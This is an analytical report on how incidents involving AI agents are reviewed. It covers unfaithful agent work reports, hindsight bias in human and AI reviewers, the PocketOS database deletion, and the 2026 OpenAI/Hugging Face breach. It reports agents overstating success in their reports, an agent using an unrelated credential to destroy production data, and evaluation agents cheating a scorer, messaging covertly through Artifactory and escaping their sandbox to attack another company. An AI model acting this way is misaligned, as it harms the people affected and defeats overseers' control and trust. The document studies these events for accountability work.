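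The median across the sessions was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to follow the plan instead of the log (rank correlation 0.55). The measure is coarse because it sorts all actions into six types and most reports make few claims. Still, the correlation gives reviewers a good reason to take the order of events from the log, when they have it, instead of from the agent's report.

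Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from the same collection and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of 339 problem claims, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Only 12 of the 339 attached a real result to the wrong version of the software, but these most resemble the errors in a merged log. In one, the agent pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy", but the health check had run on the version before the fix.

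Yang and colleagues also built an automated checker that receives the report and the record of the work that preceded it, without the user's later complaints or the agent's later admissions. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Checking a report without hindsight is therefore feasible, at least for coding work.

An error in a summary can also change what an agent does next. Chu studied the summaries that agents write for themselves when their context fills up, using small open-weight models on artificial tasks. In the task with the withdrawn approval, one summary contained the false statement that the approver had agreed, subject to a condition. Chu restarted the agent from that summary four times, and it went ahead with the renaming in two of those runs. It never did so when neutral filler replaced the false statement.

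Such errors were rare. On new test tasks, two AI readers confirmed a false authorisation in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's, though they read only summaries that a rule-based filter had flagged. Removing the false sentences cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Chu decided to pool those runs after seeing the results, and the drop was smaller in a later set, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. As with the compacted configuration file, the full trace would make the restarted agent look more defiant than it was.

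### The PocketOS "confession"

After an incident, people often ask the agent to explain itself. Its answer is also a summary, and the question usually reveals the outcome.

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent had been working in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. This also destroyed the backups on that volume. Good Morning America's *AI agent error causes mayhem at tech company* (2026) reported, based on a post on X by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, that the deletion took about nine seconds.

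Crane asked the agent why it had done this (Freedom of the Press Foundation, *wipe your own code now with agentic ai*). Crane calls the reply a "written confession" that listed the safety rules the agent had broken (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*). In it, the agent called deleting a database volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible" and said it should have asked first. One headline in the AI Incident Database, which collects press reports, quotes the agent as saying "I violated every principle I was given".

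The reply is weak evidence that the agent knew the deletion would be catastrophic and went ahead anyway, because the model wrote it after the deletion, when asked about it. A language model can list the rules that were broken by comparing them with the outcome, whether or not those rules played any part in the original choice. The reply is better evidence that the rules were in the agent's instructions, which a reviewer can check directly.

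Agents' admissions may still be more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with records of their work. All nine unsupported reports claimed success, and the records contradicted none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. But the comparison covered what the agents did, not what they had understood beforehand. Yang and colleagues started with 395 claims that agents had retracted when a user challenged them. They could not classify 56 because the records didn't establish the state of the work. They treated a retraction as a reason to look at the records, which seems right for the PocketOS reply too.

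The press accounts are also summaries, and they differ on basic facts. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April, but a trade report reproduced there gives "Friday, April 25", although 25 April was a Saturday. Mallett describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, but Anthropic supplied only the model.

More seriously, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated entry in an OECD monitor, lists "significant data loss". Mallett quotes Crane saying that three months of reservations were "gone", but adds that the company recovered its data two days later. Judging how Crane handled that weekend requires knowing that the data was at first believed lost, while measuring the harm requires knowing that it was recovered.

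To find out what the agent understood, a reviewer would need the text in its context just before the deletion, any reasoning it wrote then, and the exact command. The confession would read much the same whether the context identified the volume as production storage or contained only an identifier. In the first case, the agent misread or disregarded that information. In the second, it may have assumed that the volume belonged to the test environment.

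## Hindsight bias and outcome bias in human and AI reviewers

Even a reviewer with an accurate record of what the overseer could have seen by 14:05 may read the entries differently because they know the deletion followed. Psychologists have studied this effect in people for fifty years. More recently, researchers have looked for it in language models, which now do some of the reviewing.

### Two biases and two things that look like them

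Hindsight bias makes a reviewer overestimate how foreseeable the deletion was at 14:05. Outcome bias affects how the reviewer judges the quality of the approval. A reviewer might correctly put the risk at 1 in 2,000 and still rate the approval lower than an identical one after which nothing went wrong, so correcting a reviewer's risk estimate would not remove outcome bias. The two biases often occur together, because anyone who thinks the deletion was likely will also tend to think the approval was careless.

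The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of imagining how things look to someone who lacks a fact you have. It doesn't depend on knowing the outcome. Ana knew that volume 7 was shared, and she might have overestimated how obvious this was to Ben even if nobody had ever deleted anything. A reviewer who has spent a week studying the storage system has the same problem, and hiding the outcome would not remove it.

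Learning from an outcome is legitimate. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; a reprint of the 1975 paper that opened this field) gives the example of a judge who has seen four indistinguishable wars between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the Gurkhas win a fifth, the judge can properly raise the estimated chance of a Gurkha victory in such a war above 50%. Similarly, a company that loses data after a routine approval can reasonably decide that clean-ups are riskier than it had thought, but it would be wrong to assume that the overseer had this new estimate when approving the clean-up.

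*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for finding bias in news articles, makes a similar distinction. An article can fairly report that a policy's critics turned out to be right if it also reports that analysts were divided at the time. It shows hindsight bias if it presents the policy's failure as having been obvious beforehand.

### Fischhoff's experiments

Fischhoff gave Israeli students a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas that began in 1814. The students estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Each of the other four groups read the same account plus a sentence naming one of the four outcomes as the true one, so three of these groups read a false ending. In one run, with 20 students in each group, the averages were:

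| Outcome | Estimate by students who read no ending | Estimate by students who read that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four events. Being told an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The estimated odds roughly doubled, and they rose more for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. That is worrying for incident reviews, which mostly concern unlikely events. But the least likely outcome in the experiments had an average estimate of 6.3%, so the results give little evidence of how far a reviewer would inflate a risk of 1 in 2,000.

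The ending also changed which facts seemed important. According to one sentence in the account, British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British had won rated the sentence's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among students who read that the Gurkhas had won. A reviewer of the 14:05 approval could therefore give the cost alert too much weight even when the other 39 alerts are visible.

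Fischhoff then asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. Knowing it still raised their estimates by 9.2 points, which was not significantly less than before. Another 94 students guessed how people who didn't know the ending had answered, and knowing it raised their estimates by 8.7 points. This last task is the closest to an incident reviewer's, since the reviewer has to work out how the situation looked to someone else.

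Fischhoff's preferred explanation is that readers immediately absorb the ending into their understanding of the story and can't easily separate the two. They may also reason backwards from the ending, which hides how things could have gone differently, much as solving a maze from the exit hides the wrong turns. Investigators also reason backwards when they start from the harm and trace its causes.

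### Replications and the average size of the effect

The replication record is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one success and two failures. The success is *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), which repeated the experiment in which people are told to ignore the ending. With 890 people, it found an effect of d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The failures are a 2024 study by Pinto and a 2025 study by Seda and colleagues, who preregistered theirs (published their plan before collecting data) and concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. The team that ran the successful replication also repeated a 1977 experiment on how people react to scientific results, and found d = 0.40 with 608 people, according to FORRT's *On the psychology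 of experimental surprises*.

Three studies can't outweigh the many earlier experiments on hindsight bias. In *Hindsight Bias*, Blank, Musch and Pohl count more than 150 articles and chapters on it and cite two meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the judgement, equivalent to an effect size (d) of about 0.35. The effect was weaker when people were familiar with the task, and stronger for events that had occurred than for events that had not. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39. At that size, an average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of the people who don't.

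Some results suggest that hindsight bias depends on which estimate people are asked for. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew an outcome were first asked for its probability in hindsight, and their average answer was 59%. When the same people were then asked for a foresight estimate, the average fell to 49%, a drop about as large as the usual bias. These people could set the outcome aside, which Fischhoff's students mostly could not.

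Hindsight bias also has several components, which can move in opposite directions. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* compared people's ratings before and after they learned an outcome. Their memory of what they had expected shifted about 7 points towards the outcome, but they rated the outcome as about 13 points less foreseeable and about 9 points less inevitable than before. A negligence review depends mainly on foreseeability, so biased memory alone would not necessarily make its verdict harsher.

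Overall, the evidence suggests a real but modest average effect. It would rarely lead a reviewer to judge a clearly careful decision as clearly careless, but it could change the reviewer's judgment in a close case.

### Judging the decision itself

Reviewers usually have to judge whether somebody decided well, which is harder than estimating a probability. Baron and Hershey (1988) tested such judgments in five studies with undergraduates, who read about medical decisions and gambles. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had had, but they still rated the thinking as better, or the decision-maker as more competent, when the result was good, even though those who were asked said that outcomes should not count.

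Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, repeated one of these cases with 2,058 Americans, who rated a decision to perform a risky operation on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 1.66 when the patient recovered and 0.88 when the patient died, even though the stated risk of death was 8% in the version with the recovery and only 2% in the version with the death.

Experts show a similar pattern. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. They wrote two versions of each case, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary. The effect was statistically significant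 in 15 of the 21 cases. This suggests that the verdict on the 14:05 approval might depend on whether the company later recovered its data, which the overseer could not have known at the time.

Outcomes can also affect legal judgements. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked one group whether a city should take a precaution against a possible flood, and about a quarter said yes. Another group read that the flood had happened and was asked whether the city had been negligent in not taking the precaution, and 57% said it had. A warning about hindsight bias made no significant difference. The gap between the groups is large, but hindsight may not explain all of it, because the first group imagined an administrative hearing and the second a trial.

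Roese, Fessel and colleagues (2006) tested whether computer animations of traffic accidents, like those lawyers show in court, increase hindsight bias. The bias was more than twice as large with animations as with text and diagrams. An incident review that replays an agent's run as a smooth sequence ending in the deletion may also increase the bias. This is only an analogy, since colliding vehicles have a visible momentum that log entries lack.

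In the same study, the effect reversed when an animation stopped shortly before the crash, with viewers who didn't know the ending more confident that a crash was coming than viewers who did. Stopping the replay just before the harm may therefore also make the harm look too predictable, especially if the replay leaves out everything else the overseer was watching.

### When an outcome is fair evidence

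Judging a decision by its outcome is sometimes reasonable. Hershey and Baron (1992) pointed out that good decisions tend to have better results than bad ones, so a bad result can be evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew.

Suppose that one in five approvals at a company is careless, that harm follows 1 in 500 careless approvals, and that it follows 1 in 2,000 careful ones. If the only thing we know about an approval is that harm followed, Bayes' theorem gives

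P(careless | harm) = (0.2 × 0.002) / (0.2 × 0.002 + 0.8 × 0.0005) = 0.5

The harm raises the probability that the approval was careless from 20% to 50%. That is a good reason to investigate but not yet to blame anyone, since half of such approvals would still be careful.

The investigation then uncovers evidence X, consisting of what the screen displayed, what the overseer checked and how much time there was. If X is complete enough to settle whether the approval was careless, then

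P(careless | harm, X) = P(careless | X)

and the harm has no further weight. Baron and Hershey's students were in this position, so their reliance on the outcome was an error. The anaesthetists may not have been. A permanent injury could reasonably make an expert suspect a lapse that the case description left out, so some of the 31-point drop may be sound inference.

If a company didn't save the approval screen, the record of what the overseer saw is incomplete, and the outcome remains relevant evidence. The overseer may then look worse partly because the company didn't keep evidence that could have cleared them.

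The inference is also weak when results depend mostly on luck. If careless approvals led to harm only 1.2 times as often as careful ones, harm would raise the probability that an approval was careless from 20% to just 23%. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) argues that scoring decisions by their results makes sense only under demanding conditions. For example, the decision-maker might need the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. An engineer who has approved fifty harmless clean-ups has had little chance to learn about a risk of 1 in 2,000.

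The blog post *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* argues that hindsight bias can be rational because people are often unsure how likely they would have thought an event beforehand. Suppose an overseer can't remember whether a request seemed to carry a 1% or a 5% risk of harm, and considers the two equally likely. Their best estimate of their earlier hunch is the average, 3%. If their hunches match the real risk, harm is five times as likely after a 5% hunch as after a 1% hunch. Learning that harm occurred therefore makes the 5% hunch five times as likely as the 1% hunch, and rationally raises the overseer's estimate of their earlier hunch to 4.3%.

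This argument weakens the case against Fischhoff's students a little, since they had no reason to doubt the endings they read. But the argument applies only when the earlier opinion is uncertain and people's hunches are reliable. If the overseer wrote "low risk, about 1%" on the approval form, the later harm is no reason to think they believed anything else.

### Changing only the outcome for a language model

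A researcher can test a language model for hindsight bias by copying Fischhoff's design. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible consequences. The models estimated how likely a consequence was, sometimes without knowing what had happened and sometimes after reading that it had occurred. In the second case, Jhang told them to set the outcome aside and predict from the situation alone.

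A model that behaved like Fischhoff's students would give higher estimates in the second case. The estimates were slightly lower in all four set-ups that Jhang tested for this effect: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at a low and a high reasoning setting. For Gemini, the average drops were 1.9 and 4.0 points. The instruction to set the outcome aside lowered Sonnet's estimates by 3.9 points and Gemini's at the high setting by 0.9 points.

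Current models can therefore avoid the simplest form of the bias when asked to, and may even overcorrect. But the situations come from a public dataset, so they may have been in the models' training data. They also don't include a long log or anyone to blame.

Harder tasks have given less reassuring results. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Almeida and colleagues repeated an experiment on hindsight in judgements of legal responsibility and found much larger effects in language models than in people. Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found shifts consistent with hindsight when models saw a patient's complete timeline.

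Nakayashiki's own experiment concerns agents that write lessons for themselves after each run. It used 256 invented tasks, each with two interchangeable tools. According to the log, one tool had worked in 80% to 93% of its past runs and the other in 50% to 70%. In a scripted run, an agent chose the tool with the better record, which then worked or failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this run. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the previous result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

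The fresh sessions that had the lesson from a chance failure picked the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. Those that had an irrelevant note, or a lesson the model had written after a success, did so in 0.4% of cases. All these sessions had the same log, which showed that the other tool was better.

Part of this may be legitimate learning. When the log included a note that failures were independent one-off events, the lesson raised the rate of bad choices by about 4 points, after allowing for the effect of the failure itself. Without that note, the increase was 18 points, but a recent failure might then reasonably suggest that the tool is currently broken. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no such effect.

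The effect was clear in six of the 11 models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3, and small or absent in the Claude and GPT models. Asking the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand reduced the rate of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%.

The experiment is relevant to postmortems, which also turn a single outcome into advice. If a careful approval goes wrong by chance, an AI-written postmortem may recommend changing a sound procedure. An AI reviewer could also make the opposite error and approve a reckless run that happened to end well. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the known biases of AI judges, meaning that they ignore errors in the reasoning and look only at whether the final result is correct.

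No published experiment seems to have tested either bias directly on reviews of agent incidents. A simple experiment could give reviewers, human or AI, the 14:05 record up to the approval and tell them at random that the data was lost, that the company recovered it, or that nothing went wrong. Any difference in how the groups rated the approval would be due to the outcome they were given. Until someone runs such a test, estimates of these biases in incident reviews have to rely on studies of students, doctors and artificial tasks.

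### Hints that a judge doesn't mention

An AI reviewer can also pick up an outcome indirectly, from a label or a remark in the file. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an AI judge inspects a database that an agent has moved, confirms that all 200 rows have arrived, and gives a score of 0.99. When the file also contains a false expert note from an earlier screening, the judge again confirms all 200 rows but defers to the note, fails the run and gives a score of 0.70. The classifier's "Destructive" label in the invented case could influence an AI reviewer in the same way, even if the reviewer had checked everything the overseer could see.

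An AI reviewer's explanation may not reveal that the outcome influenced its judgement. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two answers, one labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points, but none of its explanations mentioned the dates. The study used models that are now old, and it tested the influence of dates rather than outcomes. Still, it suggests that an AI reviewer's statement that it disregarded the deletion is weak evidence that it did.

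Context doesn't always shift a reviewer's ratings in a predictable direction. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), AI judges rated the same answer differently depending on what they had seen of a discussion between other AI systems, and the ratings shifted in different directions for different judges. A company therefore can't correct for context by subtracting a standard amount from every score.

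### Information that is hard to take away

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) distinguishes between withholding information from a model and asking the model to ignore it, in the context of discrimination and flattery. A record written after the outcome can contain traces of it throughout, so withholding the outcome may not be as safe as it sounds.

Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how strong these traces can be. Tests of medical AI often use case descriptions based on hospital discharge notes, which doctors write once they know the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues took 1,053 emergency patients and compared such descriptions with a reconstruction of what the hospital had recorded around the time of arrival. Four language models had to choose the diagnosis from 50 groups:

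| What the model read | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction from arrival records | 25.4% |
| AI-written summary that passed a filter for the diagnosis | 39.7% |
| History from the discharge note | 45.3% |

Deleting diagnostic terms from all the texts lowered the scores but left the gaps unchanged. The remaining clues included abbreviations and symptoms such as "melena" (black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut). A second test on 1,091 other patients gave similar results. Zhu and colleagues explain that the gaps are an upper limit on hindsight, because the arrival records lack what the patient told the emergency doctor, so some of the extra clues may have been known at the time.

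In an incident review, therefore, deleting the sentence "the agent then destroyed the volume" from a finished timeline may not be enough to hide the outcome. An author who knew the outcome can still reveal it through which entries they describe and how they word them.

A model's training data may also include the outcome. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes this problem in finance, where training data contains both the original news about a company and later articles about how its share price reacted. A model asked to "predict" the reaction may simply recall it. Telling the model to reason as of an earlier date doesn't reliably help. In *ExAnte* (2025), Liu, Wei and colleagues found that models given such instructions often still drew on later events.

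This matters mainly for publicized incidents. A model whose training data includes press coverage of the PocketOS deletion can't review that case as if the outcome were unknown.

### Judging a run step by step

A reviewer could try to avoid hindsight by judging each decision only on the evidence available when it was made. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, which tested medical AI on 300 patient cases. At each checkpoint, an AI system recommended tests or treatments based on the evidence so far. An AI judge then rated every decision. The judge was given the final diagnosis but no evidence from after the checkpoint, and it was instructed to follow four rules against hindsight. One was not to penalise a system for missing the diagnosis before the evidence supported it.

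The judge rated 50.0% of the decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the clinicians' reference ratings. The judge's severity is consistent with hindsight bias, but the clinicians also knew the final diagnosis, so that knowledge alone can't explain the difference. Because nobody rated the decisions without knowing the diagnosis, Chen and colleagues can't show how much hindsight bias remained in either set of ratings, or whether the four rules worked.

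The clinicians' ratings were not a firm standard either. Ten annotators with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 errors, and their agreement on whether the potential harm was at least moderate was 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two reviewers of an agent incident may likewise disagree for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

Failure attribution is the narrower problem of finding where a failed run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, a set of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

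Later methods quickly improved on this. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) asked the model to consider how the run would have continued if an agent had acted differently. The model identified the right step in 47% of automatically generated cases and 29% of hand-crafted cases. Today's models are much stronger and would probably score higher.

A model with a perfect score on Who&When could still judge an overseer unfairly. Who&When defines the decisive step as the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. As with a backdated "error" label, this can be a step where nobody could yet have recognised the problem. In the invented case, the decisive step might be when the agent put the shared volume on its deletion list. Identifying that step would help the company fix the agent, but it would not show whether the overseer had any reason to refuse.

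Canale and Soulis found that cutting the trace off at the decision changes the task and apparently also which models do well. They tested whether models notice trouble in time, but did not compare how harshly the same model judges a person's decision with and without the rest of the trace.

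## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, sorted by what was known when

The break-in at Hugging Face has the fullest public record of any agent incident in 2026. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside researchers have published long accounts of it. These accounts mostly describe events in the order they happened, so anyone judging a particular decision has to work out who knew what when it was made.

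In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them, according to its technical report. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They left one another notes in Artifactory, a shared internal store of software packages, and found a way through it to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

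The outside researchers came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the attackers seem to have wanted clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked.

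### Who could see each event

The table lists the main events by event time. The last column gives the date when someone first noticed each event, according to the published accounts. That person may have had access to the relevant logs sooner, so some visibility times may be earlier than the dates shown.

| Event | Event time (2026) | Who could see it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves a file in Artifactory for the first time | 20 April | No account names anyone | Unknown |
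| An agent uses a message board and reaches the internet without permission | Late May | An internal OpenAI team | Around 26 May |
| Agents take administrator control of Artifactory | 26 June | Incident responders | 5 July |
| Agents scan the research network | 27 June | Responders, who linked the scan to a test run that used Artifactory as a message board, and on-call staff, who advised that the run need not stop | 27 June or soon after |
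| Artifactory fails under the agents' traffic | Late on 4 July | Responders, and leaders who were unaware of the message board and its significance | 5–6 July |
| Agents regain internet access and start a new board | 8 July | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as the accounts show | After the 19 July alert |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents they were | By 13 July |
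| Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 16 July | Everyone | 16 July |
| A monitoring tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | 19 July | OpenAI's responders | 19 July |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face find the same stolen credentials in their investigations | 20 July | Responders at both companies | 20 July |

The agents took control of Artifactory the day before the network scan, but responders didn't find the evidence until nine days later. As with the backup failure in the 14:05 case, a log sorted by event time would make it look as if the on-call staff already knew about the takeover when they let the run continue.

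Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, stated that the company did not know which model had powered the break-in. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. That enquiry is fairly good evidence that the people who made it did not suspect OpenAI's agents. According to OpenAI, even the 19 July alert gave no sign of a connection to the attack.

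On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. The software developer Simon Willison, who compiled a timeline from a talk by OpenAI staff, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking Hugging Face to cancel credentials.

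Hugging Face also reported finding the address of OpenAI's Artifactory during its investigation. Until the two companies shared their findings, the answer was distributed knowledge, with part of it in each company's files. The public knew even less. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, attributed the breach to an AI agent framework but named no developer. OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day.

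### OpenAI's table of key technical events

OpenAI's report ends with a table headed "Key Technical Events", which has 69 entries from 20 April to 20 July, in the order they occurred. That order suits a reader who wants to know how the agents got out.

The report's main text describes the staff observation in May and the alert in June, but the table omits both. It also omits Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July and the link OpenAI made on 20 July. The word "technical" might explain some of these omissions, since a team noticing something is arguably not a technical event. But the June alert came from a security monitoring tool, and the table includes an alert from such a tool on 19 July.

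The first entry that mentions OpenAI's responders is for 5 July. The eighteen entries before it all describe what agents did. From these entries alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that OpenAI saw the events as they happened and ignored warnings for eleven weeks, or that nobody had noticed anything before 5 July. The reader would need the main text to correct either mistake.

The entries for 19 July have a similar problem. The monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. Most of the eight entries in between are about agents gaining further access. The table doesn't show when responders learned of any of the eight, but reading them in order can give the impression that responders watched the situation get worse for five and a half hours. The table does record that the alert itself was only "later correlated" with ExploitGym.

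Some labels also seem to depend on later events. The table dates the first write to a message board after the July rebuild to 16:01 UTC on 8 July, but Wijk and colleagues date the first message on the main board to about 23:00. They report that about seven hours before posting that message, the agent had discovered that it could create entries there, and that it made several as tests before it thought of using them to communicate. If the 16:01 write was one of those tests, it became part of a "message board" only in retrospect, and an engineer who saw it that afternoon would have seen an odd entry in a cache.

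OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, has a shorter timeline of 16 entries with the same four omissions. It also lists the rebuilding of Artifactory under 8 July, alongside the agents' return to the internet, but according to the technical report the rebuilt version was running early on 6 July. Anyone using the short timeline to judge how fast OpenAI reacted would be off by about two days.

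### What nobody knew, what some staff knew and what leaders knew

A reviewer would want to examine two decisions OpenAI made before the break-in. In late June, on-call staff advised that the test run did not need to stop. On 7 July, after a pause for repairs, OpenAI approved restarting its cyber evaluations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from the runs that followed.

The people involved in the June decision had been told about the message board, or at least worked alongside responders who had found it. The responders had traced the scan to agents that were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. They do not appear to have found the previous day's administrator takeover. OpenAI doesn't say whether they had heard about the internet access that another team saw in May, or why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. Without those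 reasons, a reviewer can establish some of the information they had but not how they weighed it.

By 7 July, some people at OpenAI knew more than others. Leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were dealing with an outage and a compromised server. Responders had closed the route the agents had used to gain administrator rights, and *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. According to OpenAI, these leaders did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant.

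One team had seen an agent using the board in May, and the June responders had described it as an improvised message board. So "OpenAI knew about the message board on 7 July" is true of some employees but, according to OpenAI, not of the leaders in charge of the response.

When the evaluations resumed on 7 July, nobody at OpenAI seems to have known that the rebuilt Artifactory had another weakness. Agents used that weakness to reach the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. Nobody could have known on 7 July that agents would attack Hugging Face four days later, though someone might have foreseen an attack of that general kind.

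Approving the restart was the most important decision in the case, but no published document names the person who made it or shows what that person had read. The public accounts do give the agents' actions to the minute.

The May observation is also hard to assess. OpenAI reports that the team observed message-board activity and "instances of disallowed internet access", but doesn't say whether they took it as a warning. OpenAI describes cheating by models as a long-standing problem that researchers deal with constantly, so an agent that broke the rules to finish a task may have looked fairly ordinary to them. To test that explanation, a reviewer would need to know how many similar observations the team made that spring and what became of them.

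More evidence of what staff knew may still emerge. On 7 September, Fortune (2026) reported on OpenAI agents that had also left messages on a German wiki. Researchers found that the agents' activity there stopped abruptly after visits from web addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that employees had probably learned of it and shut the agents down. This is suggestive, but the visits don't show who made them or what those people understood. If the inference is right, another group of employees belongs in the table.

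### OpenAI's appeal to hindsight

The technical report says that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's accompanying post, published the same day, uses almost the same sentence but with "should have". "Could have" means that an earlier response was possible, while "should have" comes close to admitting a mistake, though the mention of hindsight softens it. Neither document explains the difference.

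OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, had made a similar point on X earlier in August, writing that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". He added that the investigators' theory at the time was very different from what the company now knew, and that the matter was obvious in hindsight. His statement agrees with the technical report if "we" meant the leaders of the July response, but contradicts it if "we" meant the company, because staff had come across the board twice by then.

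Jake Williams, of the security firm Hunter Strategy, asked why OpenAI had not been monitoring the tests long before the breach if it had signs that agents were attacking Artifactory. The Stack, a technology news site, wrote that a team had seen disallowed internet access and "took no decisive action". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says in its headline that OpenAI saw the signs, but in its first sentence that OpenAI missed them and failed to act on them. All three claims may be accurate if they apply to different people, but readers can't tell when the subject is just "OpenAI".

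An appeal to hindsight is most convincing for facts that became significant because of later events, such as the file an agent left in Artifactory on 20 April. Nobody had reason at the time to treat one stray file as the start of something larger.

The appeal to hindsight bias is weaker for the June alert. Responders worked out at the time that agents were exchanging messages and moving through the network in ways the test did not allow. They had no sign that this would end in a break-in at another company. Hindsight bias could lead a reviewer to exaggerate how likely the break-in looked in June, but it can't have produced a finding that responders had already made.

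The leaders have a stronger case that they are being judged in hindsight, if they really hadn't heard about the board. But then the criticism applies to the company's procedures, because two groups of staff had found the board and the information did not reach the people running the response. OpenAI accepts part of this criticism in its post, which lists weaknesses in how the company escalated early warning signs as one of the causes of the incident.

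### How the press accounts changed

Reporters writing before 26 August had to describe what OpenAI had known without the May observation or the June alert. In late July, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI had not noticed the hack while it was happening. On 5 August, OpenAI employees gave a talk about the incident at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, and reporters who heard it gave different accounts of what the company had known.

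Fortune (2026) reported the next day that OpenAI "discovered its models' messages and shut down the operation in early July". Axios wrote that OpenAI had cleared the message board by 6 July. A headline in the technology magazine WIRED, *OpenAI didn’t notice its AI agents using a message board*, gave nearly the opposite account, that the company had overlooked the board the agents used to plan their hacking.

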